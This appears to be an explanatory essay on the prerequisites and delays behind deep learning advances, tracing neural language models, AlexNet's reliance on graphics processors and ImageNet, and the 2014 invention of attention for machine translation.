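# Sequential dependency chains behind major deep learning advances

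## What a dependency chain is and how waiting can be measured

A dependency chain is a series in which each later item needed an earlier one. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses large neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than hand-written rules. Much of its progress since 2012 rests on a fairly small number of advances. Attention lets a network draw on many stored pieces of its input at once. The transformer, a 2017 network design, uses attention to process whole sequences. Scaling laws predict how a model improves as it grows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Each of these advances needed earlier results, as well as tools and datasets that had histories of their own.

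Chains take years for different reasons. Sometimes an idea has to wait for a chip or a dataset. At other times everything needed is available, but nobody has yet had the idea, tested it or believed it.

It can be hard to tell whether an idea was delayed by missing tools or by disbelief. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) described a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the few words before it. It competed with n-gram models, which count how often short runs of words occur. On one small collection of texts, the best n-gram model had about 24% higher perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word) than the neural network combined with a simple n-gram model. On a larger collection, the gap was about 8%. Seven years later, most practitioners still used n-grams. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*,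 estimates that the paper took roughly a decade to have its full impact, although he sees no conceptual difference between its model and today's largest ones. His main explanation is that neural networks were hard to train with the machines and software of the time. But he also notes that confidence in them was far from widespread before 2012, so disbelief may account for some of the delay.

### Networks, training and compute

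A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic. The program multiplies and adds the input numbers using many adjustable values, called parameters, puts the results through a simple curved function, and repeats this layer after layer. In the larger Montreal experiment, the input was the five preceding words, each represented by a list of 100 numbers, and the output was a probability for each of the 17,964 words in the vocabulary. The paper's formula gives about 11.9 million parameters for a network of that shape.

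Training sets the network's parameters using examples. The network receives a stretch of text and produces its probabilities, and a formula called the loss turns the error into a single number. Language models normally use the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The next step is backpropagation, a procedure from a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. As Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains, it starts at the final layer and works backwards, computing a gradient for each connection, which is the amount by which the loss would change if that connection changed slightly. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next word. The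 text that supplies the examples is called the training corpus, which in Montreal was about 14 million words of Associated Press news from 1995 and 1996.

Compute means the computing power, or the total number of operations, that training and experiments use. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. For each word, training the Montreal model required about two operations per parameter for the prediction and about four more for backpropagation, or some 71 million operations per word. Five passes through the corpus covered 70 million words and therefore required around 5 × 10^15 FLOP. The run took three weeks on 40 processors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundred billion times as much.

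More hardware does not necessarily shorten training runs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single Microsoft site could already do 23 runs of that size in a month. But developers have largely used such gains to train bigger models, and their longest runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, and sees no economic sense in training for longer than that.

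Today's language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous corpus, which produces a base model. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a US congressional commission, describes base models as the usual starting point for chatbots and coding assistants. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, suit people's preferences or solve problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training. The order of the stages creates a dependency, because nobody can test a method for improving capable base models until such models exist.

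### Prerequisites, ready dates and delays

Dependencies of this sort run through the whole history of technology. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes an attempt to chart them from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections between them. The chart is a directed acyclic graph, in which every arrow leads from an earlier technology to a later one, so no route loops back. A dependency chain is one route through such a graph.

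A hard prerequisite is something without which nobody could have demonstrated the advance. A soft prerequisite made the advance easier, cheaper or more convincing, but wasn't necessary. Hardware is often hard to classify, because a better method can substitute for a faster machine. The Montreal network spent 99.7% of its computation on the output layer, where it scored every word in the vocabulary for every prediction. Bengio and colleagues had already thought of remedies, including arranging the vocabulary as a tree so that the network makes a short series of choices between branches. For their vocabulary, that could have cut the work by a factor of more than a thousand. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used such a tree, removed the network's hidden layer, and quickly trained good word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Gundersen estimates the saving at five orders of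 magnitude for a vocabulary of a million words. The comparison is loose because Mikolov's models were not full language models, but faster chips look like a soft prerequisite for word vectors.

The ready date of an advance is the date its last hard prerequisite became available. The residual delay is the time from the ready date to the advance's publication. The idea itself does not count as a prerequisite, because the point is to separate the idea from its prerequisites.

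Suppose someone states an idea in 2010. It needs a processor that comes on the market in 2012 and a dataset that a university releases in 2013, and a working result appears in 2014. The dataset arrives last, so the ready date is 2013. The wait is three years, and the residual delay is one year, a plausible time for building the system, running it and writing it up.

In the reverse case, the processor and the dataset are both available by 2010, but nobody states the idea until 2014, when its author also shows it working. The ready date is 2010 and the residual delay is four years.

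| | Prerequisites arrive late | Idea arrives late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idea stated | 2010 | 2014 |
| Ready date | 2013 | 2010 |
| Result published | 2014 | 2014 |
| Time the idea waited | 3 years | none |
| Residual delay | 1 year | 4 years |

Missing prerequisites held back the field that had its idea in 2010, while the other field was short of ideas and had to wait until 2014 for one.

Let I be the year of the idea, R the ready date and A the year of the published advance. The idea waits R − I years if that number is positive, and otherwise not at all. The residual delay is A − R. It can include the years before anyone had the idea (I − R, if the idea came after the ready date) and the years spent building, testing, finding money and persuading sceptics once the idea existed and the ready date had passed. Measuring only from the idea to the result does not separate these delays. Edge's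 *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives an average of about eighteen years from the proposal of an algorithm to the breakthrough that used it, but less than three from the release of the dataset, which suggests that some of the wait was for data.

In the late 1950s, engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed a way to schedule large projects by finding the critical path, the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest and so sets the shortest possible total time. Suppose the processor in the invented example takes two years to develop and the dataset three years to collect, both efforts begin in 2010, and the experiment needs both and takes one year. The six years of work can be finished in four because the first two efforts overlap. The critical path runs through the dataset and the experiment, so finishing the processor a year early would save no time. Collecting the data in half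 the time would save one year rather than eighteen months, because the experiment would then have to wait for the processor.

This matters for estimating how much research would speed up if researchers could think faster. Researchers, human or AI, who reason ten times as fast might well have found 2014's missing idea years sooner, but they would still have had to wait for a chip to be made or an experiment to finish. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can take three months or more and find no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress.

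### Why the dates are unreliable

These subtractions are only as accurate as the dates used, and an advance seldom has just one date. Asterisk gives the example of the light-emitting diode, whose invention could be dated to 1927, when Oleg Losev had a working version, to 1962, when two American companies reinvented it, or to 1968, when Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays. In an article on the birth of the laser, Physics Today quotes a scholar named Aitken, who blamed patent law for the habit of seeing invention as "an act rather than a process". The article describes the laser's invention as taking more than three years, from a notebook entry in September 1957 to a continuously running device in December 1960.

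The start and end of the Montreal model's wait are also hard to date. Researchers usually cite the model as a 2003 paper. The journal received the manuscript in April 2002 and published it in February 2003, but Bengio's *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* had already presented the idea and the first experiments in the NeurIPS proceedings for 2000. An error of two years or more would be at least as large as the whole residual delay in the invented example. It is also unclear when the idea began. Bengio and colleagues trace learned representations of symbols to Hinton in 1986, neural networks for language to at least 1991, and the prediction of the next character to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1996. They add that Xu and Rudnicky independently proposed a neural network for language modelling in 2000. If large neural networks became practical in 2012, the idea had waited nine years counting from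 the 2003 paper, or twenty-six counting from Hinton's work.

Failed attempts are harder to find than early successes. In a nineteen-page paper, Bengio and colleagues give only one sentence to their failed attempt to use fixed word vectors, computed in advance from counts of which words occur near each other. Most failures are documented even less. This gap in the record biases the estimates toward blaming delays on a shortage of ideas. If a group tried an idea in 2011, failed for lack of data and published nothing, a historian will think nobody had the idea and won't see that missing data caused the delay.

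Secrecy causes a similar distortion. AI companies use their new systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on how AI research now proceeds exists only inside those companies. When a company publishes a result a year after getting it, or leaves it for someone else to rediscover, the measured residual delay is longer than the true one.

Hindsight is the hardest of these problems to correct for, because it affects the list of prerequisites and not only their dates. People who draw up the list after a success tend to follow the successful group's path, and everything on that path can come to look necessary. Each extra hard prerequisite can only move the ready date later and shorten the residual delay. The opposite mistake is to overlook a dull but essential component, which makes an idea seem long overdue. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas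 Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that some inventions that looked overdue turned out, on closer study, to have lacked necessary precursors. The same post dates the earliest feasible aeroplane to the late 1880s, after engines with enough power for their weight had appeared around 1880. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, which leaves a residual delay of roughly fifteen years, or less if powered flight also needed good measurements of wings. The best check on such a list is to find a group that succeeded without one of the items, which shows that the item was a soft prerequisite.

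## Image recognition and the wait for graphics processors and ImageNet, 1986 to 2012

In the autumn of 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The Toronto entry, later named AlexNet, had no correct guess for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to Understanding AI, its architecture differed little from that of the networks the French computer scientist Yann LeCun built in the 1990s. Its training method was older still. AlexNet is therefore a clear case of old ideas in deep learning that had to wait for graphics processors and ImageNet.

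### Backpropagation and convolutional networks

Researchers built neural networks as early as the 1950s, but only one layer of connections could learn. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that nobody had a good way to train more layers, and that by the early 1970s most AI researchers had rejected neural networks.

Several people then solved the problem independently. In a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credit backpropagation to work by Werbos in 1974, Linnainmaa in 1976, and LeCun and the Rumelhart group in 1985. It caught on only after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published it in 1986. Starting the chain in 1986 therefore leaves out twelve years in which the method existed but had not spread.

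LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and moved to Bell Labs in 1988. From 1989 he used backpropagation to train convolutional networks, a design suited to images, to read handwritten digits. Banks adopted the technology in the 1990s, and at one point it read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. But it did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on to other methods. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, many wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from random starting values, when the networks lacked labelled data and computation. They gave this explanation after their own approach had succeeded, but an experiment from 2010 supports the part about computation.

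### How a convolution works and why it suits a graphics processor

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Each sum depends only on the pixels under the filter, whereas each output of an ordinary layer depends on every input. The sums form a grid called a map. One filter might give high sums at vertical edges, so its map shows where those edges are. Later layers apply filters to these maps and can pick out more complicated shapes. The design assumes that useful clues lie in small neighbourhoods of an image and that the same shape can appear anywhere in it.

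AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights per filter. Each filter moved across the image four pixels at a time and produced a map of 55 by 55 sums. The layer had 290,400 outputs but about 35,000 weights. Connecting every input to every output would have required about 44 billion weights.

This one layer still needs about 105 million multiplications for each image, or 363 per output. But its outputs don't depend on each other, so a machine with enough processing units can calculate them all at once.

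Graphics processors, or GPUs, have many arithmetic units because games need to draw different parts of the screen simultaneously. The Nvidia GTX 280, a card for desktop computers, had 240. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, explain that GPU designers devote more of the chip to arithmetic, and less to memory caches and control circuits, than designers of ordinary processors do. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, assigned each output in a map to its own thread, a separate stream of instructions. The threads for a map could all read the same weights because they applied the same filters at different positions.

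Moving data on and off a graphics card is slow. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took Raina and colleagues about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that time. They therefore kept all the network's parameters on the card throughout training. That solves the transfer problem, but the card's memory then limits the size of the network.

### Graphics cards before ImageNet

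Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists a neural network run on a graphics card as early as 2004. Programmers then had to rewrite their calculations as drawing operations, and *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) calls the early speedups relatively modest. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a general-purpose language similar to C. Nvidia hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and had no particular plans for neural networks. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

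Neural-network researchers were among those who began using graphics processors for computation. By 2009 Raina and colleagues could train a network with 100 million parameters in about a day on one GTX 280 graphics processor, compared with several weeks on a dual-core processor. The earlier networks of the same type that they list had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. However, their networks learned from unlabelled images, and the paper was about training speed rather than object recognition.

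The 2010 experiment by Cireşan and colleagues is better evidence that slow hardware had been holding back an old method. They used plain backpropagation to train ordinary networks, without convolutions, on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They distorted the images slightly on every pass, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network had 12 million weights and got 0.35% of the test digits wrong, beating the previous record of 0.39%, set by a more complex method. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed around six months for the same run.

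By January 2011 the same Swiss laboratory was training convolutional networks on newer cards, the GTX 480 and GTX 580, in days instead of months. That year its networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%, compared with 1.19% for people on the same images. Hsu counts four contest wins for the group in 2011, but says these results did not change the field of computer vision because the datasets were small.

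### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li started work on ImageNet, a much larger dataset than her earlier Caltech 101, after arriving at Princeton in January 2007. Caltech 101 had 9,000 images, which she had checked herself over a few months. For ImageNet, she took about 22,000 nouns for countable objects from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Her team searched the web for images of each object, and people then had to confirm that each image showed it.

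A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and many people doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images. Li and her student Jia Deng also calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images, which would have meant finishing in about 2025.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, had opened a couple of years earlier. Li's team moved the labelling there and finished in two years. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, puts the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries. ImageNet itself depended on web photographs, image search and online labour, so it could hardly have appeared much earlier.

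The finished dataset attracted little attention, and the main computer vision conference of 2009 gave it a poster rather than a talk. Li then organised a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and fewer in 2011. Both winners used support vector machines, a rival method to neural networks, and no team entered a deep neural network in either year. The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

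### What was new in AlexNet

In 2011 Ilya Sutskever persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky to try training a convolutional network on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for such networks and used it on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10. He extended the code to run on two GTX 580 graphics cards, in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. One training run made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images and took five to six days. He spent the next year adjusting the network and retraining it. The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network reached 18.2% and would also have won easily.

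AlexNet had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as a network LeCun described in 1998. It also had three newer components: rectified linear units, dropout and an implementation that ran on two graphics cards.

A rectified linear unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Older networks mostly used smooth curves such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flatten out for large inputs, shrinking the gradients and slowing learning. Vinod Nair and Hinton described rectified units in 2010. In a test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, a small network with rectified units reached the same training error six times as fast as one with tanh units.

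Dropout switches off a random half of a layer's units each time the network sees an example. This keeps units from depending on particular other units, which reduces overfitting, the tendency to fit the training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. The two-card implementation put half of the network on each card, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers.

The second card was clearly a soft prerequisite, since it lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points and the Toronto group had already beaten the best rival with one card. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, tested an earlier network on the 2010 contest data. With one guess per image, it got 42.4% of the images wrong, compared with 45.7% for the best published rival.

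Whether dropout was necessary is harder to judge. Without it, the same group's network had an error rate of 48.6% and would have lost to the rival. But there were other ways to improve accuracy. Averaging five networks, for example, cut AlexNet's five-guess error from 18.2% to 16.4%.

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) later measured the effect of rectified units in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. They trained a network much like AlexNet on smaller images and changed one component at a time. The network classified 47.1% of images correctly with rectified units and 40.1% with tanh. AlexNet beat the best earlier system on the 2010 data by 8.2 points, so losing seven points by using tanh would have left the two systems about level. This is only a rough estimate, partly because Mishkin and colleagues set the starting weights with a newer method that may have helped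 tanh. They also found that batch normalization, a 2015 technique that rescales the values passing between layers, could substitute for rectified units. A network that combined it with older sigmoid units reached 47.5%.

Without dropout and rectified units, AlexNet would probably not have won by such a large margin, and it might well have lost. But neither technique needed new hardware or a new dataset. Each takes a few lines of code that someone could have written in the 1990s, so they count as ideas rather than prerequisites.

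### The ready date

Fast hardware was essential in practice. At one-fortieth of the speed, a single AlexNet run would have taken about seven months, and in reality longer, because Krizhevsky used two cards, both newer than the one behind the fortyfold estimate. A year of repeated retraining would have required a large and expensive cluster. But the GTX 580 itself seems not to have been essential. Raina and colleagues had fitted a network with more parameters than AlexNet onto a card with a third of the memory, and Cireşan and colleagues got only a two- to threefold speedup when they switched from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480. With older cards, training would have been slower or the network somewhat smaller.

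It is less obvious how to classify ImageNet. When Mishkin and colleagues cut the training set from 1.2 million images to 400,000, accuracy fell from 47.1% to 39.3%, and with 200,000 to 30.5%. Most labelled collections before ImageNet had only tens of thousands of images. When the researchers kept all the images but gave 32% of them wrong labels, accuracy was 40.1%, so a large, carelessly labelled collection might have been good enough. One such collection, Tiny Images, had 80 million pictures labelled only with the search terms that had found them, but they measured just 32 by 32 pixels. Search engines also make systematic mistakes, which are probably more harmful than the random ones in the experiment.

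On balance, ImageNet was a hard prerequisite for the decisive 2012 win on varied, full-sized photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues call it "the essential missing ingredient". It was the last hard prerequisite to arrive, so the ready date is 2009 and the residual delay is about three years, close to the average in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. Krizhevsky's work took up roughly the last year. Disbelief in neural networks probably explains much of the rest, since the data and graphics cards were available but nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition. Around 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks.

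| Last hard prerequisite | Ready date | Wait since 1989 | Residual delay to 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 20 years | 3 years |
| CUDA, if ImageNet is soft | 2007 | 18 years | 5 years |

If ImageNet is a soft prerequisite, the last hard prerequisite is CUDA, and the residual delay grows to five years. But there is then a good case for treating the Swiss contest wins as the advance itself, since they did not need ImageNet, and they came four years after CUDA. Under either classification, convolutional networks lacked the necessary hardware or data for at least 18 of the 23 years between 1989 and 2012.

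## From encoder-decoder translation networks to attention, 2013 to 2015

A translation program has to turn a sentence of any length into another sentence, usually of a different length and sometimes in a different word order, whereas AlexNet always received an image of the same size and chose among the same 1,000 labels. Attention came out of attempts to translate with neural networks alone. A group at the University of Montreal published it in September 2014, about a year after the laboratory started working on translation.

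### Recurrent networks and LSTM

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the new item, h_{t−1} is the old state, and f is a small network whose weights are the same at every step. The network can therefore process a sentence of five words or fifty, and its state after the last word depends on all of them.

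Training is the hard part, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by another factor at each step it goes back through. If that factor is typically one half, the gradient shrinks to about a millionth of its size over twenty steps, and the network learns almost nothing about how early words should affect late ones. Sepp Hochreiter analysed these vanishing gradients in a 1991 thesis. In 1997 he and Schmidhuber published a remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM).

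*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) explains the core of LSTM as a memory cell that follows the rule x(t+1) = x(t) + g·i(t). Here i(t) is the new input and g is a gate, a number the network computes from the context. When g is close to zero, the cell keeps its old value, possibly for many steps. Because the old value enters the sum unchanged, the gradient doesn't shrink on its way back through the cell.

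### Translation with two recurrent networks

In 2013, standard translation systems were phrase-based. They stored a large table of phrases with their translations and used statistics to choose and combine entries. Neural networks mostly supplied one extra score for choosing among possible translations. That year Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom built a network that turned a whole sentence into a vector and the vector into a translation, but they used it to re-rank candidate translations from an existing system.

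*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, June 2014) introduced a design with two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence word by word, and its final hidden state summarizes the sentence. The decoder starts from this summary and produces the translation one word at a time, basing each word on the summary, its own state and the previous word. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct translation more probable.

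Cho and colleagues also introduced a gated unit, similar to LSTM but simpler, and got no meaningful results with ordinary tanh units. Like Kalchbrenner and Blunsom, they used their network only to help an existing system, here by scoring pairs of phrases. This raised the BLEU score of a phrase-based system from 33.30 to 33.87. BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality, is based on how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human translation of the same sentence, with a penalty for output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and scores are comparable only on the same test set.

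Ilya Sutskever, who had persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet, was at Google by then. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used a pair of LSTMs to do the whole job of translating English into French. Each had four layers of 1,000 cells, and together they had 384 million parameters, more than six times as many as AlexNet. One graphics card could process only about 1,700 words per second, which was too slow, so the group spread the network over eight cards and reached 6,300. Training took about ten days. At the single-card speed, the same 7.5 passes through the data would have taken about a month.

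A single network scored 30.59. Five networks together scored 34.81, above the phrase-based baseline's 33.30 but below the 37.0 scored by the best system in that year's translation contest.

### Why one vector loses long sentences

The encoder's summary is the same size regardless of sentence length. In the Montreal networks it had 1,000 numbers, or 100 per word for a ten-word sentence but only 20 per word for a fifty-word sentence.

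Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) measured the effect in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*. Their network scored 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on the whole test set, while the phrase-based system did slightly better on the whole set than on the short sentences. Part of the drop could have come from training on sentences of at most 30 words, but the group found a similar pattern when training on sentences of up to 50. The errors also look like lost information. A Montreal network correctly translated the first half of a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, but then turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into French for "based on his state of health".

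One remedy was to cut long sentences into pieces. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) translated each piece separately and joined the results, which raised the BLEU score from 13.92 to 20.86. Even random cuts raised it to 16.60. But the method can't move words from one piece to another, so it suits only pairs of languages with similar word order.

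The Google results complicate this diagnosis. Sutskever and colleagues had expected their LSTM to fail on long sentences, but they found no decline up to 35 words and only a slight one beyond that. They credited feeding in the source sentence backwards, which puts its first words close to the first words of the translation and so shortens the gradient's path. Reversing the source raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6, and they suspected it would have helped the Montreal networks just as much. Their summary was also eight times as large as Montreal's, at 8,000 numbers. The bottleneck was real, but its severity depended on the network's size and how well it trained, and a group with enough hardware could partly avoid it.

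### How attention works

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) replaced the single summary of the source sentence with a vector for each word. Its encoder has two recurrent networks, one running forwards through the sentence and the other backwards. Joining their states at word j gives an annotation h_j, which reflects the words on both sides, but mostly those nearby.

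Before producing word i of the translation, the decoder has a state s_{i−1}. A small network compares this state with each annotation and gives an alignment score:

e_ij = v · tanh(W s_{i−1} + U h_j)

The vector v and the matrices W and U hold learned weights. A high score means that source word j matters for the next output word. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

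α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

Finally, the weights are used to average the annotations into a context vector, which the decoder uses to choose its next word:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Suppose a network is translating "the red car" into "la voiture rouge" and has just produced "la". Real annotations had 2,000 numbers each, but two numbers per annotation are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Source word | Annotation | Score | Exponential of score | Weight |
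| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| red | (1, 3) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| car | (3, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The first number of the context vector is 0.114 × 1 + 0.844 × 3 = 2.65, and the second is 0.114 × 3 + 0.844 × 1 = 1.19. The result is close to the annotation of "car", which helps the decoder produce "voiture". For the next word, the decoder has a new state. If "red" now scores 3 and "car" scores 1, the context vector becomes (1.19, 2.65), close to the annotation of "red". The largest weight has moved back from "car" to "red" because French puts this adjective after the noun.

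The network learns which words correspond without being given the alignments. A small change in any weight changes the context vector slightly, so backpropagation can train the scoring network with the rest of the model. Picking only the highest-scoring word would prevent this, because the choice jumps from one word to another. Spreading the weight also helps with phrases such as "the man", where the decoder needs information from both words to choose the French article "l'" over "le" or "la".

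Attention must compute a score for every pair of source and output words, so translating twenty words into twenty takes 400 scores. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but warned that it might limit other uses.

### Scores with and without attention

The Montreal group trained networks with and without attention on the same English-French data. The networks' vocabulary had 30,000 words, and a marker for unknown words replaced all other words.

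| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Phrase-based | not applicable | 33.30 | 35.63 |

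Attention added almost nine points to the score of networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Both runs took about 110 hours on one graphics card, and the network with attention completed fewer than half as many training updates, so extra training can't explain its lead. Its score also showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more, whereas the score of the network without attention fell steeply as sentences grew longer.

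The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the weighted average, because the network with attention also had a second, backward encoder. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) separated the changes better. In its English-to-German tests, a basic form of attention raised the score from 14.0 to 16.8, and refinements raised it to 19.0.

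### How the idea arose

Dzmitry Bahdanau had the idea while he was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory. He described it in an email to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who published the account in December 2024. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* quotes and summarises it.

Bahdanau had come to the laboratory sceptical that a vector could represent a sequence of words. After helping with the encoder-decoder project and earning an offer of a PhD place, he looked for a way around the bottleneck. He first considered using two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and the other through the translation, an idea inspired by Alex Graves's RNN transducer, an earlier network for relating two sequences. This seemed too complicated to build before his internship ended, so he tried a simpler version in which the cursors moved in step. It worked, but he found it inelegant.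 He then thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor, remembering how his gaze had moved between two texts when he did translation exercises at school. The new network worked on the first try. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

Kyunghyun Cho tells much the same story in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*. He moved to Montreal in August 2013, and Bengio offered him four possible topics, including translation. Cho had no training in translation and thought nobody else in the laboratory did either. Bahdanau explained attention to him one morning, and within three or four days they could see that it worked. These are memories from a decade later, but the two men agree on how quickly the idea succeeded.

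They also agree that hardware shaped the work. The Montreal group ran its networks on one GPU, while Sutskever's team used eight. Cho thought companies were better placed to add data and computing power, which left a university group to look for a better algorithm. The shortage of hardware seems to have pushed the group towards attention. Bahdanau recalls that they hurried to publish because they knew Google was ahead.

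### Relatives from 2013 to 2015

*Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, August 2013) had already used a weighted average over a sequence, in a network that turned typed text into handwriting. The sequence of pen movements was about twenty-five times as long as the text, and the network had to determine which letter it was writing. Graves first tried the RNN transducer, with discouraging results. He then gave the network a soft window, a weighted sum of the letters near its current position. The network set the window's position and width at every step, but the window could only move forwards. This works for handwriting, but in the car example the window could not have moved back from "car" to "red". Bahdanau's version removes this restriction because its weights depend on the content of the annotations rather than on a moving position.

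Two more related papers followed in October 2014. In one, Graves and colleagues at Google DeepMind connected a network to a table of memory vectors that it could read and change. To read from the table, the network produces a key, compares it with every row and applies softmax to the similarities. The output is the average of the rows, weighted by the softmax values, which is nearly the same calculation as in Bahdanau's work in Montreal. Graves and colleagues cite that work as a precursor, so the publications were not fully independent, although Bahdanau says theirs had no influence on him.

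At Facebook, Weston, Chopra and Bordes combined a network with a long-term memory in *Memory Networks* (2014). *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) explains that their network picks two supporting memories in turn, taking the highest-scoring one each time, and that its training data must mark which stored sentences support each answer. It therefore lacks the soft average that let the Montreal network learn alignments from translations alone. These projects appeared at nearly the same time, which suggests that several groups could have reached the idea by 2014.

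Jürgen Schmidhuber claims a much earlier origin for attention. In 1991 he described a network that quickly changed the weights of a second network, and researchers showed in 2021 that this is equivalent to a simplified form of attention. Turing Post found no evidence that the 1991 work influenced the Montreal group.

In August 2015 Luong and colleagues simplified the scoring. Instead of running a small network for each pair of words, they could multiply the decoder state and the annotation number by number and add up the products. In the car example, a decoder state of (1, 0) gives exactly the scores 0, 1 and 3, and a state of (0, 1) gives 0, 3 and 1. This dot product needs no extra weights, and the transformer later used a scaled version of it. Luong and colleagues also tested a local form of attention that covers only a window of 21 source positions, to reduce computation on long texts.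 Training took 7 to 10 days on a single graphics card.

### What attention was waiting for

Working encoder-decoder translation came just before attention, so it looks like attention's last hard prerequisite. If it was, attention's ready date is June 2014 and its residual delay is three months.

Anyone could have foreseen the bottleneck without building the network, since a fixed-size vector can't hold unlimited detail. Sutskever's team did foresee it, but they were largely wrong about how it would affect their own network, so such reasoning is a poor guide to how serious a problem will be in practice. The poor scores on long sentences gave the Montreal group a good reason to work on this weakness rather than another, and a baseline to beat.

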